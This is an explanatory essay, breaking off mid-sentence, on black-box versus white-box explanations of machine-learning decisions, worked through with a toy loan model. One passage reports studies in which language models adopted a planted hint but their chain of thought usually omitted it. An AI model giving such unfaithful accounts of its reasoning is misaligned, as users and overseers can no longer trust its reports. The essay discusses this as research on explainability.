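# Black-box and white-box explanations of machine-learning decisions: do end users need to see a model's latent representations?

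## The question and the terms it needs

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Engineers gather examples, such as old loan applications and their outcomes, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. The people who then use the model, such as loan officers, doctors reading scans and pilots, often want to know why it gave a particular answer. An explanation can cover only the model's inputs and outputs, or it can also show some of what the model computed in between.

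In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) asked whether people who only use a model need to see its latent representations, and left the question open. Their white paper came from the certification workgroup of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme with industrial members from aeronautics, rail and the car industry. The workgroup studied what makes it hard to certify safety-critical systems that contain machine learning, and listed explainability among seven main challenges. It considered only models that finish learning before the system goes into service.

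Designers and end users (people who work with a model's outputs without having built it) may both ask why the model put a case in a certain class, or what role an input variable played. Delseny and colleagues add that a designer may also ask for the latent space, the internal representation that training has produced. They found it "not clear" whether end users need access to the latent space (which they call the white-box approach) or whether explanations based on input and output variables are enough (the black-box approach).

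Researchers still disagree about whether end users need to see a model's latent representations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that reliable deployment does not necessarily require explaining algorithmic processes to end users, since people can observe and check what a system does. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, describes models with intermediate features designed for experts to read and alter.

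### Input, output and latent space

The input to a model is a list of values x, such as the pixels of a picture or the entries on a form. The output y is the answer. Many models take two steps to get from one to the other. They compute a set of intermediate values z from the input, and then compute the output from z:

z = h(x), y = g(z)

The values in z are the latent features, and together they make up the latent space. (Delseny and colleagues write h with a subscript θ for a whole model, so their h covers both steps.)

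Take a lender whose model uses three entries from an application form: income I and debt D, both in thousands of euros, and the number of years Y that the applicant has lived at the same address. The model computes

z₁ = max(0, I − D), z₂ = max(0, 5 − Y), s = z₁ − 4·z₂

and approves the loan if the score s is 10 or more. The expression max(0, …) turns any negative number into zero, an operation that neural networks also use, under the name ReLU. Here x is the form, z is the pair z₁ and z₂, and the score and the decision are the output. A person who reads the formulas can see that z₁ is the income in excess of debt and that z₂ is the number of years by which the applicant falls short of five. Those names are the reader's own. The model holds two numbers.

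Suppose an applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two years at the address. Then z₁ = 18 and z₂ = 3, the score is 18 − 12 = 6, and the model refuses the loan.

Real networks are much larger. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). The operations fall into about 100 layers, and each layer computes between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel. An engineer can treat the values at any of these layers as z, so what counts as "the" latent space depends on which layer the engineer chooses. A latent feature may be one unit in a layer or a weighted combination of several units, called a direction.

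Nobody writes these features by hand, but some of them make sense to people. Sankaran recounts an experiment on BERT, a language model, in which researchers collected sentences containing the word "fair" and computed the model's internal vector for the word in each one. The vectors fell into clusters, with legal uses ("fair use") in one, mathematical uses ("fair coin") in another, and civic uses ("world's fair") in a third. The latent space therefore separated different senses of the same word. However, some units or directions may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

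### What each kind of explanation would show

Imagine the loan officer with the refused application on the screen.

A feature attribution gives the officer a number for how much each input contributed to the score. Many attribution methods compare the applicant with a reference case. The refused applicant scores 24 points lower than a reference applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10, five years at the address and a score of 30. The attribution divides this gap into −10 for income, −2 for debt and −12 for the address. If the reference is instead an applicant who only just qualifies, with an income of 25, a debt of 15 and five years at the address, the figures are +5, +3 and −12. Income now counts in the refused applicant's favour instead of against them, although the model and the application are the same.

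A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. This applicant has three simple ones: an income of 34, a debt of 8, or a third year at the address. Each alone would have been enough, bringing the score to exactly 10.

Both of these are black-box explanations, because the officer sees only input variables, a score and a decision. A white-box explanation would also show the latent features, z₁ = 18 and z₂ = 3, and perhaps the calculation 18 − 4 × 3 = 6. Without names, the officer has to work out what the two numbers mean. A concept-based explanation supplies the names, so the screen reads "income beyond debt: 18" and "years short of five: 3". The lender could also show the formulas for z₁ and z₂, from which the officer could work out that a sixth year at the address would not raise the score, and that once debt exceeds income, more debt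 would not lower it.

### Interpretability and completeness

Delseny and colleagues describe a trade-off between an explanation's interpretability and its completeness. Interpretability means that a person can connect what the explanation presents with their own mental model. In their example, most people who see a series of pictures of a falling ball recognise at once the usual path of a falling body. Completeness is the capacity of a description to serve a given goal, and it has two parts. Precision is the amount of detail a person needs to draw the right inference; predicting where a ball will land, for instance, does not require general relativity. Scope is the set of conditions under which the explanation holds with that precision.

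The counterfactual about a third year at the address is highly interpretable and precise enough for somebody who wants to know what would have secured this loan. But its scope is narrow. It holds only for this income and this debt, so it is little help to an officer who wants to predict the decision on the next application. The full formulas hold for every applicant. They are also interpretable because the model is so small, but the formulas of a model with 50 million parameters would hardly be interpretable.

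Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish local interpretability, where a person can understand the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, where a person can follow the logic of the whole model. They also consider how much time the user has, since someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan decision allows time for a longer one.

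The white paper takes both terms from Gilpin and colleagues but changes the meaning of completeness. In the earlier paper, completeness means describing accurately how a system operates, and an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A list of every operation and parameter would be perfectly complete. In the white paper, Delseny and colleagues instead define completeness relative to a goal. An explanation that leaves out the latent space will usually be less complete by Gilpin's definition, but it can be complete by the white paper's if the user's task requires no more.

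In the white paper, understanding means the ability to infer how a system will behave without experimenting on it. Researchers can test something close to this by asking people to predict a model's output on new cases. A model's simulatability is how well people can make these predictions.

### What the method reads, what the user sees and what the user can change

"White-box" and "black-box" can refer to how much access to the model an explanation method needs, what the user sees, or how much control the user has over the model. These meanings are easy to confuse.

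A heat map, for example, marks the parts of a picture that mattered most for a classification. Gilpin and colleagues describe two ways to make one. In the occlusion method, a program covers one part of the picture at a time, reruns the network and records how the output changes, without needing to read the network's internals. The gradient method is more efficient and uses the network's parameters to calculate directly how sensitive the output is to each pixel. With either method, the viewer sees a coloured picture and nothing of the latent space. A gradient heat map is therefore a black-box explanation, even though the program that made it read the network's internals.

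The same is true of the loan. A programmer can rerun the refused application with three years at the address and see the score rise from 6 to 10, or can work out from the formulas that each year up to the fifth adds four points. Either way, the officer receives the same figure. Some of the rule-extraction methods that Gilpin and colleagues review likewise examine a network neuron by neuron and produce if-then rules about the inputs.

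Chatbots cause the opposite confusion, because many of them write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text can look like a view of the inside, but it is an output and may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what the model really computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that it often does not. In one set of tests, researchers put a suggested answer in the question. The models usually adopted it and wrote a derivation that led to it, but the chain of thought mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper also cites *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that work like a lookup table for sums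 of roughly that size with features that calculate.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava challenge the tests with hints. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short narrative has to leave out much of what a network does. Many of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Even so, a user who has only the text cannot tell whether it left out something that decided the answer. Suppose the lender's front-desk chatbot wrote that the loan was refused because the applicant's debt was high. That explanation is plausible, but it omits the deduction for the address, without which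 the applicant would have scored 18 and the model would have approved the loan.

The natural language autoencoder, a system that renders a model's internal activations as text, is a borderline case because it reads the activations but shows the user a description of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same doubt about these descriptions as with the chatbot. Developers score each description on how well another step can reconstruct the activations from it, and a description can score well without being a faithful explanation.

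*Pando* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models with planted decision rules, formally separates the sources of information an evaluator may hold. D is a record of queries and responses, V is an explanation the model has given in words, and W is the output of a method that reads the model's internals. A theorem bounds how much adding W to D and V can improve the evaluator's predictions of the model's output on a new input. If V describes the rule sufficiently, black-box access can match any white-box method. A loan officer who had the lender's rule in plain words could predict every decision, so knowing the values of z₁ and z₂ would not improve those predictions.

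Explanations also differ in what they let the user change. A what-if tool gives the user the least control. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) contrasts numerical and textual explanations with interactive ones, in which users adjust inputs and watch the result. The loan officer might change two years to three, for example. With access to the latent space, the officer could set z₂ to zero for this one applicant, perhaps because the recent move was for a new job, and the score would become 18. An officer with permission to change the model could instead reduce the weight on z₂ from 4 to 2. This applicant would then score 12, and so would everyone else with the same z₁ and z₂.

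A concept bottleneck model is a system of this kind. Its middle layer holds concepts that experts have labelled, such as wing colour in Sankaran's example of bird pictures. A user can switch the wing from red to yellow and see what the model would have predicted. A developer can also remove the influence of a concept, such as a loan applicant's race, altogether. Much earlier, as Delseny and colleagues recall, expert systems ran on if-then rules that the domain expert using the system could read and correct directly. However, a screen can display z₂ without letting anyone change it, and an officer can overrule a decision without seeing any latent feature.

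### Black-box models and black-box explanations

A black-box model is different from a black-box explanation. Guidotti and colleagues use "black box" for systems whose internal logic is hidden from the user. The logic may be hidden because it is a commercial secret, as with COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, or because it is complex. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) points out that a model can be hard to understand even when people have its complete mathematical formula, and that the boundary between white-box and black-box models is often blurred.

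The lender's model is about as transparent as a model can be. If the lender tells the applicant only that a third year at the address would have been enough, that is a black-box explanation of a white-box model. Engineers do the reverse when they show users a few named latent features from a large network that nobody understands as a whole. The literature does not always distinguish the type of explanation from the type of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states that review papers had "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

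### End users and affected persons

The loan officer is an end user. The applicant is an affected person, someone whose case the model helps to decide but who may never operate the system. According to Sankaran, applicants typically ask how to change their application so that the lender approves it. The officer has to decide whether to accept the model's answer, on this application and on many others.

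Delseny and colleagues mostly use "end users" to mean operators, such as drivers, pilots and doctors who review a diagnosis. But in a footnote they mention a right of "end users" to information under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. The passage they quote gives this right to the data subject, the person whose data a system processes. *XABPs* (2025), on explanations in automated business processes, likewise gives a customer making an application as its example of an end user. Sometimes the same person is both operator and data subject, as when someone photographs a mole with a phone app and reads the result.

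## The case that inputs and outputs are enough

Defenders of black-box explanations usually start from what a person wants to do with an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) consider people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants, who may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that people can do all of this without any account of the model's internal logic, and that counterfactual explanations are the right tool for it.

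The refused applicant scored 6 and needed 10. An income of 34 instead of 30, a debt of 8 instead of 12, or three years at the address instead of two would have raised the score to 10. The applicant learns from this what the refusal depended on. If they have lived at the address for three years, they have found an error in the lender's data and can contest the decision. If the data are right, the applicant knows what to aim for before applying again.

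Wachter and colleagues take the idea from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. In the paper's version of this condition, q explains someone's belief in p if they would stop believing p were q false. Such an explanation describes only the believer, and the belief may be foolish, as when someone trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn. Similarly, the counterfactual about the address shows what the lender's model depends on, whether or not people who have just moved are worse borrowers.

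The paper also questions whether lay people could use an explanation of a model's internals. The networks it discusses have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. Companies also want to keep a model's workings private to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system, and a counterfactual reveals very little about those workings.

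Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) reached a similar position in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* by studying American law. Their group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists examined when people must explain their decisions and what those explanations must contain. The duty to explain varies a great deal, much more than the required content does. A judge imposing a criminal sentence must give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently.

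A person can answer all of these questions from inputs and outputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore treat explanation as distinct from transparency. They argue that people can explain a computer's decision without following the bits through it, just as they can explain their own decisions without describing the signals in their neurons. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed. If the decision changes inappropriately, the investigator has a legally sufficient explanation and the lender can keep the model secret. The lender may still want to investigate further whether bad data or a bad algorithm was to blame.

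Wachter and colleagues' argument does not necessarily apply to the loan officer, who handles many applications and is not contesting a decision about themselves. The question about similar cases is closer to the officer's work. How well a black-box explanation answers any of these questions depends on how a program produces it.

### Searching for a counterfactual

During training, a program holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the parameters fixed and adjust the input, looking for an altered application x′ that minimises

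λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application and y′ is the score the applicant wants, which is 10. The first term is large when the score is far from the target. The second, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered application is from the real one. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program solves the problem with a low λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

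The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the inputs. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much the input varies from person to person. To calculate it, the program finds the median of the input across the data, then each person's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances. Dividing a change in an input by its MADₖ makes the change count for less if people differ widely on that input and for more if they are much alike.

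Suppose that among past applicants this deviation is 10 for income, 5 for debt and 4 for years at the address. An income of 34 is then 4/10 = 0.4 away from the real application, a debt of 8 is 4/5 = 0.8 away, and a third year at the address is 1/4 = 0.25 away, so the third year is closest. With λ at 0.01, the search adds only about a fifth of a year, for a score of 6.9. At 0.1 it adds 0.92 years, for a score of 9.7, and at 1 it adds 0.99 years, for a score of 9.97. If applicants' time at their addresses varied less, with a deviation of 1, the third year would be at a distance of 1 and the program would recommend the higher income instead.

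Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. With plain squared differences, the nearest approved application has €222 more income, €222 less debt and almost eleven more months at the address, which is correct but awkward advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, then searched for the changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. Plain squared differences gave worse results here, including an earlier grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the weighted distance, the search changed the exam score but not the grade-point average, and it also changed the race of the two black students in the sample.

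The search usually needs access to the model's parameters, as a gradient heat map does. It also starts from several random points, because a complicated model can have many local solutions. The different solutions it finds can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

### Shapley values

A feature attribution identifies the main factors in a decision. A common way to calculate one is with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, in game theory, to divide a group's gains among its members. Applied to a model, the method divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among the inputs.

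The program needs a value v(S) for every set S of inputs. One common choice is the score of a mixed application, which takes the inputs in S from the applicant and the rest from the reference. Starting from the reference, the program puts in the applicant's entries one at a time and records how far each one moves the score. How far an entry moves it can depend on which entries are already in place, so the Shapley value of input i is its average effect over all possible orders:

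φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

A reference applicant with an income of 36, a debt of 10 and five years at the address scores 26. Replacing the income with the refused applicant's 30 lowers the score by 6, regardless of which other entries have already been replaced. Changing the debt to 12 lowers it by 2, and changing the years at the address to two lowers it by 12. The attributions are therefore −6, −2 and −12, which add up to −20, the full difference between the reference applicant's score of 26 and the refused applicant's score of 6.

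The order in which inputs are added matters for somebody with an income of 10, a debt of 20 and five years at the address, whose score is 0. If income is added first, it lowers the score from 26 to 0, and debt then changes nothing. If debt is added first, it lowers the score by 10 points, and income lowers it by the remaining 16. The averages are −21 for income and −5 for debt. Three inputs have eight possible sets, but thirty have more than a billion, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample.

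A loan officer who wants to know why two similar applicants got different answers can use one as the reference for the other. But the attributions do not show what change would be enough to reverse a decision. An applicant cannot tell from the −12 for the address that one more year there would have secured the loan.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the method in 2016. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then chooses the simple model g, often a linear formula with few inputs, that minimises

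Σ over u of π(u) · (f(u) − g(u))² + Ω(g)

where u is an altered copy, π(u) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The user sees the coefficients of g.

For applicants similar to the refused one, the surrogate for the lender's model is I − D + 4Y − 20. The officer can see that each thousand euros of income adds one point and each year at the address adds four. The surrogate matches the model exactly while income exceeds debt and the applicant has lived at the address for no more than five years. For somebody with the same income and debt but seven years at the address, the surrogate gives 26 and the model gives 18.

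The result also depends on how far the copies differ from the original. If the program varies only the years, uses every whole number from 0 to 10 and weights them equally, the best-fitting line gives two points per year instead of four. Wachter and colleagues criticize local surrogates in general for this problem. They say that the estimated importance of a variable can differ widely even when the model has only one variable, and that the developer has to trade the formula's accuracy against its simplicity and the range over which it holds. They also doubt that lay people could use local surrogates, so their case for black-box explanations is a case for counterfactuals in particular.

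A counterfactual is also easier to check. The officer can enter three years instead of two and see whether the lender's model approves. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, uses this difference to answer an argument by Durán and Jongsma. They say that an explanation tool cannot justify trust in a black box unless somebody first shows that the tool itself is transparent, which starts an endless regress. Buijsman accepts that it is hard to know whether a linear approximation matches the model's reasons. A counterfactual, however, correctly identifies the smallest change under a distance function that the developer can publish, and feature-importance methods correctly report part of the model's behaviour. Neither makes the model transparent, but both avoid the regress.

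### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that nobody asks people to explain their inner workings. An officer who turns down an applicant gives reasons, which may leave out much of what influenced the decision. The paper quotes a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards, so an officer could be influenced by the applicant's clothes without knowing it.

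The argument uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain behaviour: by physics and chemistry (the physical stance), by how the parts of a mechanism work together (the design stance), or by beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, that explains her decision very well, and a list of her brain states would only obscure it. Zerilli and colleagues say that people have never had to give design-level explanations of their decisions. They argue that software should have to meet the same standard when it takes over a decision of this kind, and that explanations like Mary's are preferable to ones about the tool's "architectural innards". One kind of explanation they recommend lists how much each input contributed. A driver whom an insurer's model rates as likely to have an accident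 would learn how much age, experience and the number of trips at night each contributed to the rating.

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wrote that regulators must be able to require more transparent systems in certain safety-critical fields, such as law, medicine and finance, even if those systems are less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decision-makers cannot provide such transparency either, and they worry that the rule could keep out the systems that would improve these fields most.

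Their diagnosis that people overestimate how well they understand each other has some support. Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society on a paper by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, gives a practical reason to keep the human standard for AI-assisted official decisions. The agency remains fully responsible for the decision, and citizens can question it in ordinary language.

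Buijsman attributes a more radical argument to London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they were right to because it was effective. London concludes that people should likewise judge algorithms by their results. Buijsman replies that doctors could always explain prescribing aspirin by pointing to its effect on similar patients. He compares a diagnostic model to the doctor's reasoning or instruments, which people do expect to be explained, rather than to the pill.

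In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. A person could accept the first and still reject the second, because there may be reasons to ask for more transparency from a machine than from a person.

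*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) offers such reasons. People design algorithms and can change them far more easily than they can rewire a brain, so they carry more responsibility for what algorithms do. They can also often describe an algorithm's design, while neuroscientists cannot yet do the same for a person's decision. The paper's main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the stabilising software a wrong angle, and the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing, but to understand the accident, investigators needed to know that the software's design relied heavily on one sensor.

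The example shows that design explanations matter to the people who build, certify and investigate aircraft, but it is weaker evidence about end users. Pilots in that situation would have needed to know that the software was acting on a false sensor reading, which is an input. The software was also conventional code with a design that engineers could describe in words, unlike the latent features of a trained network.

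Günther and Kasirzadeh also imagine an image classifier whose reasons people cannot access at all, which they call a proper black box. Its network has 1,200 inputs, each the colour of a pixel, and a decisive latent feature is the seventh power of one pixel value divided by the cube of another, multiplied by a third and by the cube root of a fourth. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs, so an explanation like Mary's is unavailable and only a design-level explanation is left. If that is right, the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose does not fit every system. But an end user would gain nothing from seeing the formula, so the example shows that a black-box explanation can fail, not that a white-box explanation would do better.

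### The lesson of expert systems

Users could read the rules in expert systems, but this did not make the decisions of large systems understandable. MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, had a rule that if an organism was gram-negative and had the form of a coccus, there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. Delseny and colleagues report that as such systems grew, they had too many rules, and users could not see why the system selected some and not others to reach a conclusion. Zerilli and colleagues likewise note that even simple rules can produce complex results that nobody can make sense of afterwards.

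Repeating the rules that had fired did not solve the problem. According to Delseny and colleagues, the system had to summarise its many inferences and let users explore the summary by asking "what?", "why?" and "how?". A second generation of expert systems was designed both to draw conclusions and to explain them as an expert would, taking account of what the user did not know.

This counts against a simple white-box view, that access to a model's internal steps is enough. A neural network's users would start from a worse position than MYCIN's, because MYCIN's rules used medical terms and a network's latent features have no names. Wachter and colleagues add that many of the old explanations convert easily into counterfactuals. If a system recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, the user can also learn that lower inflation would have changed the recommendation.

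However, the engineers of the second generation still explained the system's reasoning, by summarising it and letting users ask about it. Their experience supports giving users a well-organised explanation rather than a raw display, but that explanation could include some information about the system's internal workings.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

The refused applicant has three true counterfactuals that each change one input, and any number that combine changes, such as an income of 32 with a debt of 10. Somebody has to decide which ones the applicant sees, and a lender that expected questions about the address rule could mention only income. Using a distance function does not remove this choice, because the nearest counterfactual switched from the address to income when the spread of past applicants changed.

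In the law-school test, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race, which revealed that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for the white students changed only their exam scores, so those students would have seen no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

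They recommend giving a person several different counterfactuals instead of one, chosen according to what that person can do, which variables can change and which disclosures the law requires. They leave the rules for choosing them to future work. A what-if tool would leave the choice to the applicant.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent built on a large language model should combine explanation methods and fit the result to each user. It supports the plan with a bank of 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists may ask. This could help an officer who does not know which explanation to request. But another opaque model would then make part of the selection, and somebody would have to check what it left out.

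White-box explanations have the same difficulty. The lender's model has two latent features and an officer can look at both, but a large network has thousands, and whoever designs the screen has to decide which to display.

### Changes that a person cannot make

Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. Nobody can change their race or become younger. The applicant can reach three years at the address only by waiting, and by then their income and debt may have changed and the lender may have replaced the model.

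A developer can prevent the search from changing certain inputs. If the address must stay the same, the program returns the higher income or the lower debt. Wachter and colleagues also limit the search to values that occur in the training data, as they did with a network that estimated diabetes risk from eight measurements. One woman learned that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her plasma glucose concentration had been 158.3 and her serum insulin level 160.5.

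This does not tell her how to reach those levels, or what else would change if she did. The search treats the inputs as independent, although in life they change together. A person who changes career to earn more, for example, may have to move house and so lose the years at the address. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation. They say an accurate causal model would help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but would be very hard to build and to explain to lay people. The limitation matters more for end users than Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. According to Paterakis and colleagues, decision-makers want to know how a prediction would change under a feasible intervention, and a counterfactual that ignores cause and effect can answer that question wrongly. The latent space would not solve this problem either, because it holds what the model learned from the data, and a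 model can predict well from correlations that are not causal.

For the other two aims, an impossible change can be as informative as a possible one. A black student cannot act on being told that a white student with a somewhat higher exam score would have had an average prediction, but they could use this information to challenge the prediction. A developer who removed race from the search to make the advice more practical would also remove the evidence for that challenge.

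### Inputs that mean nothing singly

Unlike income, debt or years at an address, a single pixel has no meaning that everybody understands. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a counterfactual for the dog classifier in which the network would have found a dog if a certain pixel had been blue. This could be true and still explain almost nothing, because the colour of that pixel may make no difference in the next picture.

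Counterfactual searches over whole images have a related problem. Researchers who study adversarial examples look for the smallest change to an image that makes a network classify it differently, and Wachter and colleagues observe that this is a search for a counterfactual. The changes are often barely visible, and the altered image seems to fall just outside the range of real pictures, so it does not describe a possible situation that a person could learn from. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals need further research before people can rely on them to explain image classifications.

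One remedy is to use larger units. LIME groups neighbouring pixels into patches and removes whole patches to see how the output changes, so a user might see that the classifier depended on the region around a shovel. The highlighted region shows only where the evidence was, and Buijsman points out that people then tend to assume the network recognised a shovel, when it may have responded to the colour, the shape or some more complicated combination.

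Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose translating the inputs into terms that people use. A hospital's system may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient, while a doctor would talk about sepsis or hypertension. Developers can train a second program to recognise such terms if they have many examples of raw data with the right label. This works best when they know the terms beforehand. If a dispute is about the patients' age and nobody recorded it, the developers cannot add it to the explanation later without new data.

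Testing whether a model relies on the terms is harder than recognising them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that showing a security camera's software does not discriminate by gender would require a second face that matched the first in everything except gender. Without such a test, a doctor may learn that the patient's data fit the label "sepsis" and that the model predicted a high risk, but not whether the model relied on anything like sepsis to make that prediction.

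## The case that users need to see the internal representation

A doctor who sees only the patient's data and the risk score may have no good way to find out whether the hospital's model relies on anything like sepsis, because that depends on what the model computes in between. Some researchers think users need to see more, but they disagree about what to show them. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people who make important decisions should have models simple enough to read. Others would keep neural networks and translate their latent features into concepts that users already know. Some philosophers of science also argue that nobody can make a complex system safe without knowing how its parts work together.

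### Models that people can read

Rudin objects to building an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model reproduced the first exactly, people could use it instead. If they still need the first, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which ones.

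A surrogate can predict a model's answers well and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal record alone. If both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could predict the model's answers fairly well from race alone. A judge who read the surrogate would believe the model used race when it did not. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary reoffending score. ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such formulas summaries of a model's predictions rather than explanations.

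This argument works well against surrogates such as LIME, but not against every black-box explanation, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. The statement that a third year at the address would have secured the loan is true of the lender's model, even though it could not replace the model. The test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe, resubmitting a case with only the race changed, would also expose the misleading surrogate.

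Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because users often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine its score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and many may not realise this. Suppose the refused loan applicant has a parent who is willing to guarantee the loan. The officer cannot tell from the counterfactual about the address whether the model has already counted the guarantee, but can tell from the formulas, which do not include it. A list of the model's inputs would show this just as well, but the formulas also help the officer decide how much the guarantee should count, since they show how many points each thousand euros and each year is worth.

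Complicated models also make human error more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin's alternative is to train models that are readable from the start. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the algorithm produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS.

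Rudin denies that a readable model must usually be less accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find faults in the data and improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable models were.

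COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand and people could read it if its owner published it. Her case is most convincing for data in tables, where entries such as age already mean something. Such a rule list also has no latent space to show, because it predicts directly from age and criminal record. If the loan officer can have an equally accurate rule list, there is no need to ask about latent features. The question matters for images, where Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in performance.

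### From pixels to concepts

A heat map shows only where the evidence is, as in the shovel example. Rudin gives a starker example, in which two heat maps of the same dog photograph look almost the same, although one shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence for a flute.

Sometimes knowing which part of an image a model used is enough to reveal a problem. One network that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on the images and indicated the type of machine. A heat map over that word would have alerted a radiologist, and Rudin accepts that an after-the-fact explanation could have exposed this one. But if the heat map had highlighted the lung, it would not have shown what the network had found there.

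In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) aim to fill this gap with concepts such as "yellow beak". People identify a bird by its beak and plumage rather than by pixel values. If a network has learned similar concepts, they must be in its latent space, so an explanation that mentions them has to draw on that space. This argument depends on the network having learned such concepts, and researchers have developed several ways to find out whether it has, or to make it use them.

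### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to look for a chosen concept in a network that nobody had designed around concepts. A developer collects pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and others that do not. The developer runs them all through the network and records the activations z at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups with a flat boundary

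w · z + b = 0

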